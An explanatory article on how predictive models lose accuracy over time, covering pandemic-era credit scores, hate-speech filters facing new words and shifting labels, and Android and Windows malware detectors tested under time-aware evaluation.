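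The default rate was low partly because the definition of a missed payment had changed. Under the CARES Act, a relief law passed in March 2020, people with government-backed mortgages could pause their payments for up to 18 months, an arrangement called forbearance. Lenders had to keep reporting these borrowers as current if they had been up to date before the pause. *What Happens during Mortgage Forbearance?* (2021), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that about 8% of the mortgages that entered forbearance by May 2020 were already delinquent. Credit records then showed most of these as current, in some cases without the borrower making any payment.

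Credit scores are partly based on payment records. Liberty Street Economics' *What’s Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021) reports that scores rose by an average of 14 points in a year for mortgage borrowers who had used forbearance and by 7 points for those who had not. The New York Fed researchers attribute the difference to credit records that counted paused payments as made, and they warn that scores might become less informative for a while.

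Payment records on debts that forbearance did not cover suggest that the risk had not fallen. Among borrowers who had used mortgage forbearance, the delinquency rate on car loans, credit cards and other consumer debt rose by one percentage point to 5.8% in the year to March 2021. Among other mortgage borrowers, it stayed at about 2%. Yet credit scores rose more for the borrowers who had used forbearance.

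### Card balances and the average score

In *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, a Boston Fed study, Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021) found that the average household score rose seven points between March and September 2020, after holding at about 712. The lowest scores changed most, with the 5th percentile rising 16 points. Forbearance affected too few people to explain the national rise.

The researchers found that credit card use was the most important factor in the rise in scores. Scoring models use utilisation, the share of a card's limit that the customer has borrowed, as a sign of risk. During the lockdowns people spent less, and government payments helped many of them to pay off debt. A 10-percentage-point fall in utilisation was associated with a rise of about 9 points in the score. On this basis, lower card use accounted for roughly 30% of the rise in scores in the second quarter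 of 2020 among the tenth of households with the lowest scores, and 40–45% among the rest.

To estimate the effect of forbearance, Kowalik and colleagues compared households that stopped paying their mortgages in 2019 with those that stopped in 2020. For households with no other overdue debts, the first quarter of missed payments lowered credit scores by 13.7 points in 2019 but only 0.9 points in 2020. Households that were in forbearance and not paying made up less than 2% of the sample. If each had lost 13 points, the average score would have risen by 4.14 points between March and June 2020 instead of 4.4. Forbearance therefore accounts for about 6% of that rise.

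The Boston study also casts doubt on the New York Fed's explanation for the 14-point and 7-point rises. When Kowalik and colleagues compared households with similar starting scores, those in forbearance who had stopped paying gained less than those who kept paying, by 1.5 to 4.8 points in the highest and lowest quarters of the distribution. Borrowers with low scores were more likely to use forbearance, and low scores rose more with or without it. Forbearance users also cut their card balances by 23%, compared with 15% for other mortgage borrowers. Much of the difference between 14 and 7 may therefore reflect who used forbearance. However, the two studies cover different periods and groups, and the Boston comparison leaves out people who were already behind on their mortgages, whose scores could rise the most when their records changed to current.

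Forbearance and lower card use affected the validity of credit scores differently. Forbearance hid missed payments, so scores were based on wrong information. The fall in card balances was real, and owing less makes a household safer. But a low balance is more likely to last when it comes from careful budgeting than when it comes from closed restaurants and a government cheque. The same utilisation therefore indicated a higher future risk than before, which is an example of concept drift.

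### Delinquency after the support ended

*The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency*, a 2023 essay from the St. Louis Fed, examined people whose scores had improved. For each quarter, it selected people aged 20 to 64 whose score had been below 600 three years earlier but above 600 one year earlier. Before the pandemic, credit card delinquency in this group followed a pattern similar to that in the whole population. The gap between the two then widened and stayed wider than in the past, which suggests that people who improved their scores during the pandemic were less financially secure than those who had done so before.

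Inflation and higher interest rates after 2021 weaken this comparison because they may have hurt people with a history of low scores more than the average person, which would widen the gap even if scores meant the same as before. A stricter test would compare people who reached a given score before the pandemic with people who reached the same score during it. Car loans allow a partial check because delinquency data exist for fixed score bands. The Federal Reserve (2024) reports that delinquency among car-loan borrowers with scores below 620 rose from 12% at the end of 2019 to 15% in the third quarter of 2023. This is consistent with a given score having come to mean more risk, though a harsher economy could produce the same rise.

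In *The Dangerous Myth of "Credit Score Inflation"*, the credit score developer VantageScore maintains that its model was still performing as intended, while acknowledging that default rates were rising at all score levels. Both could be true if the score is meant only to rank people, since it can keep its discrimination while losing its calibration.

Student-loan relief kept scores distorted for longer. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Credit score transitions during the COVID-19 pandemic* lists the pause in federal student-loan payments among the likely causes of higher scores. Payments resumed in late 2023, but the government kept missed payments out of credit reports for another year, so they began to appear in large numbers only in early 2025. According to the New York Fed, more than two million borrowers with newly reported missed payments lost over 100 points each in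 the first quarter of that year.

Few of these people could have become that much riskier in three months. Their scores had lacked student-loan information for almost five years, and then it all arrived at once. The new scores could also overstate risk. Scoring models base the weight of a missed payment on years when borrowers had been paying regularly, and after such a long pause some people may have lost track of their loans. If so, a missed student-loan payment in 2025 would predict default on a car loan less well than one in 2019 did.

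### What US bank supervisors expect

From 2011, the main US guidance on such problems was SR 11-7, a letter in which the Federal Reserve asked banks to review each model at least once a year. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance sets no interval, so each bank decides when to check a model based on how it uses the model, how much money is at stake and what data are available. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

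SR 26-2 describes two ways to test a model in use. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or market conditions change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, for example by testing old predictions against later defaults. If the errors are large or persistent, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance also mentions overlays, which are corrections staff apply to a model's output. For instance, a bank that distrusted pandemic scores could have temporarily raised its minimum score.

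Outcomes analysis depends on outcomes being recorded correctly. A bank that checked its predictions against credit bureau records in 2020 would have found few missed mortgage payments and little reason to worry. According to the New York Fed researchers, mortgage companies were still reporting some loans to investors as delinquent while the credit bureaus listed them as current. Comparing the two sources would have shown that the bureau records left out missed payments.

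SR 26-2 applies the same principles to models that a bank buys from outside, including many credit scores, even when the seller keeps the code and data secret. It also advises banks to consider the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions. That advice is relevant to credit scores because a bank may use the same score to approve loans, set interest rates and forecast losses, and a distorted score would affect all three.

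The guidance is not enforceable. It says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act if a bank's poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls. SR 26-2 therefore covers a boosted-tree model that predicts mortgage defaults, but not an AI assistant that reads mortgage applications and recommends a decision.

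## Hate-speech filters and changing language

Newspapers and social platforms use hate-speech filters to remove comments automatically or to pick out the ones a human moderator should check. These filters have to classify whatever people write, whereas a credit model receives the same fields on every application. People keep coining words, changing what old ones mean and finding new groups to attack.

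### How a filter comes to depend on words

A simple text classifier starts from a list of words, usually the most frequent ones in its training comments. It turns each comment into one number per listed word, xⱼ, based on how often the word occurs, and calculates

score = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ

Training sets the weights wⱼ from comments people have already labelled, so a word that occurs mostly in hateful comments gets a positive weight. A word not on the list adds nothing to the score, even if it is hateful.

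"Gammon", a British word for ham, became a political insult. Suppose a filter's training data contain equal numbers of hateful and harmless comments, and "gammon" appears in 2 hateful ones and 38 harmless ones. The filter then divides the odds that a comment is hateful by 19 if it contains the word. If the word later appears in 30 hateful comments and 10 harmless ones, it should multiply the odds by 3, but the old filter still divides them by 19.

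Larger language models read each word in context, so they can often tell whether "gammon" means the ham or the insult, but they can still learn shortcuts. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recount in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Perspective, a widely used Google service that scores how toxic a text is, once rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic.

Four kinds of change can make a hate-speech filter less accurate. People coin new words, and old words take on new meanings. New topics and targets appear, as happened when the COVID-19 pandemic brought more hostility towards Asian people. Judgements of what counts as hateful also change, for instance when a platform rewrites its rules or a group reclaims a slur once used against it.

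New words and topics are mainly covariate shift. A changed judgement about what is hateful is concept drift, because the same text now has a different correct label. A new meaning can be either, depending on the model's inputs, as with the lender's missing question about savings. When "gammon" gains a new meaning, its relation to hate changes for a filter that only counts words, which is concept drift. For a model that uses the whole sentence, the word may just appear in an unfamiliar context, which would be covariate shift.

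### German newspaper comments, 2018 to 2020

In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) studied 256,173 comments that readers submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators checked every comment before publication and rejected 16,850, or 6.6%. The researchers discarded accepted comments at random until there were as many accepted as rejected. They described each comment by the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs, and used software that automatically chose and combined the best of 15 types of classifier.

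The researchers trained two models on equal numbers of comments. The first used only comments from the first year. The second used comments from all 20 months, about a third of them from the last eight. They then tested both models on other comments from the last eight months.

They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged comments that really are abusive) and recall (the share of abusive comments that the model flags):

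F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 averaged over the two classes.

| Test month | Trained on the first year | Trained on all 20 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
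| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

Over the whole test period, the first model scored 0.590 and the second 0.632. Developers usually test on a random sample from the same period as the training data, which is close to how the second model was tested. Such a test would have overstated the filter's performance on future comments.

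The gap between the models widened when the pandemic began. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in March and April. Most of the frequent new words that spring named topics, such as lockdowns, mask rules and virologists, and few were insults. The new subject seems to have hurt the older model's performance more than new slurs did.

Outdated training data cannot explain the whole decline, because the second model's F1 also fell, by two-thirds as much as the first's. Justen and colleagues point out that most of its training comments were old too. The later comments may have been harder to judge, or the moderators may have changed their standards. F1 also depends on how common abusive comments are, which could vary by month because the researchers balanced the classes only across the whole dataset.

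The second model gives a rough idea of what retraining could recover, although the study did not retrain a model as time passed. The older model averaged 0.628 in the four months before March and 0.517 from March to June, when the second model averaged 0.614. Training on more recent comments therefore made up for most of the drop. The newspaper could not have done quite this well at the time, because the second model's training data included comments written after some of those in the test.

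In another experiment, Justen and colleagues split the data into five four-month blocks, trained a model on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 on later blocks but hardly at all on earlier ones. They suggest that news vocabulary accumulates, so recent comments still contain most of the older words. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in language models each trained on a single year's text. The models' predictions worsened with distance in time, more so for later years than for earlier ones.

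### Twenty language models on six years of posts

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models handle changing language better. Its 20 models included eleven open ones from the FLAN-T5, FLAN-Alpaca and mT0 families, DeepSeek LLM-7b, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. Four more were versions of RoBERTa, a smaller model, trained on examples written to fool earlier versions. The last two were moderation services, Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API. The test texts were English Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2022, taken from a Singapore dataset. The team told the models to classify each text as respectful or toxic, without giving them examples.

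GPT-4o had the best average score. The table shows yearly F1 for five of the models.

| Model and class | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hateful | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, non-hateful | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| FLAN-T5-xl, hateful | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| FLAN-T5-xl, non-hateful | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
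| Perspective, hateful | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Perspective, non-hateful | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mT0-large, hateful | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| mT0-large, non-hateful | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| FLAN-T5-small, hateful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FLAN-T5-small, non-hateful | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Most models became worse on hateful posts and better on non-hateful ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that the models rely too much on older associations, such as that of "gammon" with ham, and miss newer ones.

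However, the mix of posts also changed. FLAN-T5-small apparently labeled every post non-hateful. If q is the share of posts that are non-hateful, such a model has a precision of q, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2q/(1 + q) on the non-hateful class. Its scores therefore imply that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the test in 2017 to about 30% in 2022. When hateful posts become rarer, false alarms make up more of what a model flags, so its F1 on hateful posts falls even if its error rates on hateful and non-hateful posts stay the same.

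Together, these shares and the two F1 scores determine each model's error rates. GPT-4o caught about 80% of hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022, but the proportion of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from 30% to about 36%. Even if neither rate had changed, the lower share of hateful posts in 2022 would have reduced its F1 on those posts from 0.76 to 0.64, close to its actual score of 0.60. The paper's example of the decline, mT0-large, caught about 48% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 44% of the others in both years. Perspective's rates also barely changed.

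FLAN-T5-xl did get worse, catching 73% of hateful posts in 2017 and 65% in 2022, while its false alarms rose from 22% to 29%. But the 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts, so even these differences could be due to chance. The yearly scores are mostly evidence of label shift in the test data, and only weak evidence that changes in language made the models less accurate.

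### New words and benchmark rankings

The second experiment in *Hatevolution* tested the effect of new words directly. It used 341 pairs of sentences that differed only in that one sentence replaced a word with a new one from 2020 to 2023 that had the same meaning. Some of the new words named new things ("long covid"), some combined existing words ("doomscrolling"), and others were old words with new senses ("ice" for a petrol or diesel car). Because both sentences in a pair meant the same thing, a model should have classified them the same way.

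Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective, which classified the sentences most accurately, in 2.9%. Larger models were not always more consistent. FLAN-Alpaca-xl changed its label in 14.1% of pairs, compared with 4.0% for the smaller FLAN-Alpaca-large. A low rate is not always a good sign, since a model that gives every text the same label has a rate of zero. The experiment had no control in which one old word replaced another, so it cannot rule out that some models are sensitive to any change of wording.

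Di Bonaventura and colleagues then compared the models' rankings in these two experiments with their rankings on four standard, undated hate-speech benchmarks. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Standard benchmark | Correlation with yearly posts | Correlation with new-word test |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | −0.07 |
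| Dynabench | −0.15 | −0.31 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.19 |

All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the results do not show that filters with better benchmark scores do worse on changing language. But a strong positive relationship between benchmark scores and performance on the yearly posts is unlikely, since the highest of the four intervals for those posts ends at 0.24. The benchmarks would therefore have been little help in choosing a filter for those posts.

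Time may not be the reason, though, because the benchmarks also differ from the Singapore posts in source, subject and definition of hate. The benchmarks also correlate only modestly with one another, at 0.36 on average. The four RoBERTa models had been trained on earlier rounds of Dynabench, which could raise their rank only on that benchmark. Isolating the effect of time would require old and new posts from one source, labelled in the same way and with the same share of hateful posts.

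### Newer models on a decade of Persian tweets

*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) tested newer models over a longer period. Its dataset has 1,000 Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022, and three native speakers labelled every tweet. The table gives the average yearly F1 score for each half of the decade.

| Model | 2013–2017 | 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, no training examples | 0.415 | 0.583 |
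| GPT-5, no training examples | 0.578 | 0.778 |
| LLaMA-3, trained on each year separately | 0.542 | 0.726 |
| LLaMA-3, trained on other tweets from 2020 to early 2023 | 0.646 | 0.845 |
| LLaMA-3, trained on all ten years | 0.728 | 0.849 |

Every model did worse on the early tweets, including the one trained on all ten years. The researchers suggest that the LLaMA-3 model trained on recent tweets did worse because the language had changed, but one likely reason for the drop across all the models is again the share of hateful tweets, which was about 18% in the earliest year and 48% at the peak, according to the paper's figures. A filter that always caught 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 15% of the others would score 0.64 when 18% of tweets were hateful and 0.82 when 48% were.

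Comparing the last two rows avoids much of this problem, since both models were tested on the same tweets. Training on all ten years improved F1 by 0.082 in the early half and by only 0.004 in the later half. This is better evidence that distance in time reduces accuracy, although the two training sets also differed in who labelled them. However, it concerns a recent model classifying old tweets, whereas a deployed filter is an older model classifying new ones.

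A larger model reduced but did not remove the need for labelled examples. GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, did far better than LLaMA-3 when neither had examples, but worse than LLaMA-3 trained on suitable tweets.

Implicit hate, which uses no slurs or open hostility, remained very difficult to detect. LLaMA-3 and Gemma-3, both trained on all ten years, had an average F1 of 0.84 on explicit hate but scored only 0.04 and 0.06 on implicit hate. In one tweet that LLaMA-3 missed, the writer asks some clerics what colour of rope they would like. None of the words is hateful, but Persian readers would recognise a call to hang the clerics. GPT-5 missed fewer such tweets but wrongly flagged more harmless metaphors. Bokaei and colleagues found that cultural and historical references caused the most errors. Such references are also likely to change with the news.

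### Everyday words that became slurs

In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 19 English words that have both a neutral and a derogatory sense. They compared American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024, many of them from extremist forums. They started with more than 21,000 entries from existing lists of offensive words and filtered them by dictionary definition and frequency. They then asked two Gemini models to judge the remaining words, first as a linguist of the early twentieth century and then as a modern one. Finally, the researchers checked the words the models judged to have changed from harmless to hateful.

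The words became insults in different ways. Some began as names for plants, animals or objects, such as "snowflake" and "swine". "Karen", a name, and "shill", an occupation, became stereotypes, while "inbred" began as a technical description. Most of the words kept their old meaning, so a filter cannot simply block them. "Snowflake" appears 10,836 times in the newspapers and 1,923 times in the modern posts, where it can be an insult or refer to the weather.

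The list shows that words can have both senses, but it does not date the changes, because the counts cover every use of a word without separating the two senses. Some of the insults are also much older than the comparison suggests. English speakers have called one another swine for centuries, but newspapers rarely printed such abuse. For the same reason, all 19 words appear to have moved from neutral to offensive, and the data contain no reclaimed slurs. The selection was also unstable. Two runs of the same Gemini model agreed on only about 20% of words, so the researchers pooled ten runs of each model and kept the words that both models had found.

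### Labels that change with the people who give them

Filters learn from human judgements, which can change even if the language does not. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, point out that most language research assumes an annotator's labels are stable over time. Researchers can check this by asking the same person to label the same text twice, but those who do usually ask both times in the same session, when people may remember their first answer.

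Annotators also change as they work. For *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018), annotators could ask to see the surrounding conversation, and they needed it less and less as they went on. The researchers took this as a sign that the annotators had learned to recognise hate speech. If so, the first and last labels in the dataset may reflect different levels of skill.

Tiredness can have the opposite effect. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, identified nine people whose accuracy at labelling simple pictures fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. They chose these nine because their accuracy had fallen, so the figure does not describe annotators in general. Pictures of cats and lorries also have right answers, while careful people may disagree about whether a joke is hateful. In *ParsHate*,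 agreement beyond chance was 0.69 for whether a tweet was hateful but only 0.51 for whether the hate was implicit, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The date of labelling also determines which changes a study can detect. The German moderators judged each comment when it arrived, so their labels would reflect any change in the newspaper's standards. The Persian annotators labelled a decade of tweets for a single project, so their standards were more consistent, but their labels don't show how people would have judged each tweet when it was written. A filter can seem stable on a dataset labelled this way and still not match current rules.

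### Spelling to avoid the filter

Filters also change the language they screen. Users who know about a filter may change a word's spelling, replace it with a symbol or use a code word. People often call this algospeak, although *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) traces the idea back to the veiled language of writers under totalitarian regimes. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found players on the gaming platform retyping a blocked word in a different form right after the filter hid it.

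Disguising a message this way can also make it harder for readers to understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, altered 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation in various ways and to various degrees, and gave them to seven language models. The more words they altered, the worse the models generally were at recognising the misinformation and reconstructing the original wording. The study did not test human readers or hate speech, and a community that shares a code could understand far more than an outsider. But a writer who wants a large audience can alter only so much before too many readers stop understanding.

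When people respell words to get past a hate-speech filter, its past test results become a poor guide to its future performance, much as when malware authors probe a detector for weaknesses. Respelling can also make monitoring misleading, because a fall in blocked comments may mean that people have become more polite or that they have learned what the filter misses.

### Perspective and the studies that relied on it

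Updating a filter can solve some of these problems, but it causes trouble for anyone using the filter to measure toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017. The service scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of those papers and to remove toxic text from training data in 29.

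Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it, and users could not keep an older version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text openings that researchers use to provoke toxic output from language models. Perspective had rated 21,744 of them toxic by September 2020. In February 2023 it rated 11,676 of the same texts toxic, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%).

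The change also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, listed 37 language models whose outputs Perspective had scored at different times. When the researchers rescored the outputs in April 2023, the main toxicity score changed for 13 models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs had not changed. Because newer versions of Perspective tended to give lower scores, a model added later could look safer than an equally toxic one added earlier.

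The newer scores may have been more accurate, for example if Jigsaw had corrected the model's tendency to flag harmless mentions of identity. Finding out would require new human labels. Either way, the comparisons were unsound because they mixed results from different versions.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers rescore all old outputs before comparing them with new ones. They also advise benchmark maintainers to keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model, so that a change in the scores reveals a change in the service. Researchers will soon be unable to do either with Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another.

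Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores as a fixed reference for those texts, but not to score new ones. The alternatives to Perspective have similar faults. Detoxify, a popular open-source classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's own datasets, and OpenAI's moderation service can also change without a change of name. Researchers can keep an exact version of an open model such as Llama Guard, but they write the definition of harm into the prompt themselves, so they need to save the prompt as well.

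A platform needs a filter that is updated as language changes, while a researcher comparing results across years needs one that stays the same. A provider could serve both by numbering its versions, keeping the old ones available and scoring a shared set of texts with each new release.

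## Malware detectors and authors who adapt

Malware is software written to do harm, for instance by stealing passwords or locking files until the owner pays. It earns its authors nothing if a detector stops it, so they change their files when a detector catches the earlier ones. Some commenters also respell words to get past a hate-speech filter, but most never think about the filter, and a child's face doesn't change in response to being recognised by a face matcher.

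### When the population reacts

Suppose a detector catches 95% of one kind of malware and 40% of another, and the first kind makes up 90% of the total. Malware authors abandon the files it catches and make more like those that got through. Each new batch therefore contains the two kinds in the same proportions as the files that escaped from the previous batch.

| Batch | Share of the well-detected kind | Malware caught |
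|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 89.5% |
| 2 | 43% | 63.6% |
| 3 | 6% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 40.3% |

The detector still catches each kind of malware as well as it did at the start, but more of the malware is now of the kinds it catches poorly. Retesting on the original files would not show this, because those files have the original mix of kinds.

Past decay is also a poor guide to future decay. The detection rate falls by 26 percentage points, then 20, then 3, and stays near 40% until somebody writes a third kind of malware that the detector hardly ever catches. The operator can't predict from the earlier figures when that will happen.

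In this example, the malware changes only because the detector is in use, so deployment causes the detector's decline. Publishing a detector might speed up that decline. *Trident* (2026) cites research in which malware authors learned from publicly available detection tools, but that does not show how much faster a public detector declines than a private one.

Harmless software changes too. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared Android apps from each year up to 2025 with apps from 2013, and found that harmless apps had drifted further than malicious ones. A detector would probably make more mistakes as it aged, even if malware authors ignored it. The studies below measure the combined effect of both kinds of change.

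### Random splits and knowledge of the future

Two well-known Android malware detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, date from the 2010s. Drebin lists an app's features, such as the permissions it requests and the network addresses it contains, and adds up a weight for each. MaMaDroid summarises which functions in the app call which others, and uses a random forest to classify the app from that summary. Researchers reported F1 scores as high as 0.99 for such detectors.

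Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed in *TESSERACT* that the way researchers tested the detectors had inflated these scores. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. An app counted as malware if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they excluded apps flagged by one to three. The table gives the F1 of both detectors under four test designs.

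| Test design | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Tested on apps older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of closely related files. A random split usually puts some members of each family in the training data and others in the test data, so the detector has already trained on a relative of nearly everything it has to classify. In real use, new families appear after training, but a random split lets the detector train on them in advance. Older apps were also easier to recognise than newer ones, the same pattern Justen and colleagues found with German newspaper comments.

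Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- Within each test period, the malicious and harmless files must come from the same dates. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by spotting functions that did not exist when the older apps were written.
- The share of malware in the test must match its share in actual use, which the team estimated at about 10% for Android.

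Breaking the third rule can hide decay completely. When the researchers kept the time order but used 90% malware in both training and testing, Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, while a detector that flagged every app would have scored 0.95.

### Area under time

A single F1 for two years of testing does not show when the errors occurred. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculated F1 for each month and summarised the resulting curve by its area under time, or AUT:

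AUT = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (Fₖ + Fₖ₊₁)/2, summing over k = 1 to N − 1

where Fₖ is the F1 in month k and N is the number of months. Suppose that a detector scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.50, so

AUT = (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.50)/3 = 0.70

A perfect detector would have an AUT of 1. A detector that scored 0.7 every month would also have an AUT of 0.70, but its operator would have much less reason to worry in month five. AUT is useful for comparing detectors over a fixed period, but operators still need the monthly scores to decide whether to keep using one.

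A longer test in *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the earlier paper, illustrates the problem. The researchers trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following four years. They did the same with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. The table shows the AUT for each year of testing.

| Detector | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
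|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The 2018 paper had found the neural network more robust than Drebin over two years, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.58. Over four years this advantage disappeared.

The quarterly figures are even less regular. Drebin's AUT was 0.75, 0.74 and 0.74 in the first three quarters, so an operator extrapolating from them would have expected hardly any decay. But the AUT fell to 0.31 early in the third year, recovered to 0.55 late in the fourth, and dropped to 0.14 in the final three months.

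### Newer detectors and the files they miss

Kan and colleagues say that drift is less pronounced for Windows programs and PDF files than for Android apps. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence from 3.2 million files of six types, mostly Windows programs, first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The researchers trained boosted trees on files from the first 52 weeks and tested them on files from the last 12. The trees had an AUC above 0.99 and caught 94.5% of malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files.

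Half of the test files were malicious, which makes the results look better than they would in many real settings. If only 1% of files were malicious, about half of all alarms would be false at the same error rates. Twelve weeks is also a short test, since Drebin too held up for nine months.

The detector did worse than its average on two groups of files. The researchers tested it on 2,709 files from 75 malware families absent from the training data, and on a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had missed at first. The area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.90 for the new families and 0.57 for the challenge set, compared with over 0.99 for the ordinary test.

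This measure falls when malware is rarer, and malware made up only about 1% of the new-family test and 2% of the challenge test, so its rarity explains part of the drop. Rarity cannot explain why results were worse on the challenge test than on the new-family test, because malware was more common in the challenge test. The ordinary AUC, which does not depend on how common malware is, was also lower, at 0.954 compared with over 0.99 in the ordinary test.

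The challenge set is hard because its files resemble what existing detectors miss, and the new detector has much the same weaknesses as the antivirus products. Age does not explain the difficulty, since the files come from all 64 weeks, including those that supplied the training data. The test may understate the problem. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it when rescanned at least 30 days later, so malware that every product still missed would count as harmless.

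The decline is much larger over longer periods. Kamol and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on later years. The table shows the results for boosted trees using features similar to Drebin's.

| Test years | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

The AUC fell far less than F1, which suggests that the detector could still rank apps fairly well but that its cut-off for calling an app malicious was no longer suitable. Changes in the share of malware could also explain some of the fall in F1. F1 varied widely between years, with standard deviations of 0.24 to 0.32 for the two later periods. When the researchers combined three kinds of features, boosted trees did better on 2018–2025 (0.48) than on 2016–2017 (0.40), but these results are for the best-performing combination in each period, which an operator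 could not have known in advance.

### What labels buy

Retraining requires correctly labelled new files, and labelling malware by hand is slow. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites older estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day reached the Google Play Store, while an average company could examine 80. The usual approach is active learning, in which analysts label only the files that the detector classifies with the least confidence.

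Pendlebury and colleagues simulated monthly retraining with different numbers of labels. The table adds the time the labelling would take at 80 apps a day.

| Apps labelled over two years | Days of work | AUT, Drebin | AUT, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 709 (1%) | 9 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 45 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 90 | 0.796 | 0.656 |
| 71,988 (all) | 900 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

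For Drebin, labelling 1% of the apps gave more than half the improvement of labelling all of them, and labelling 5% gave 85% of it.

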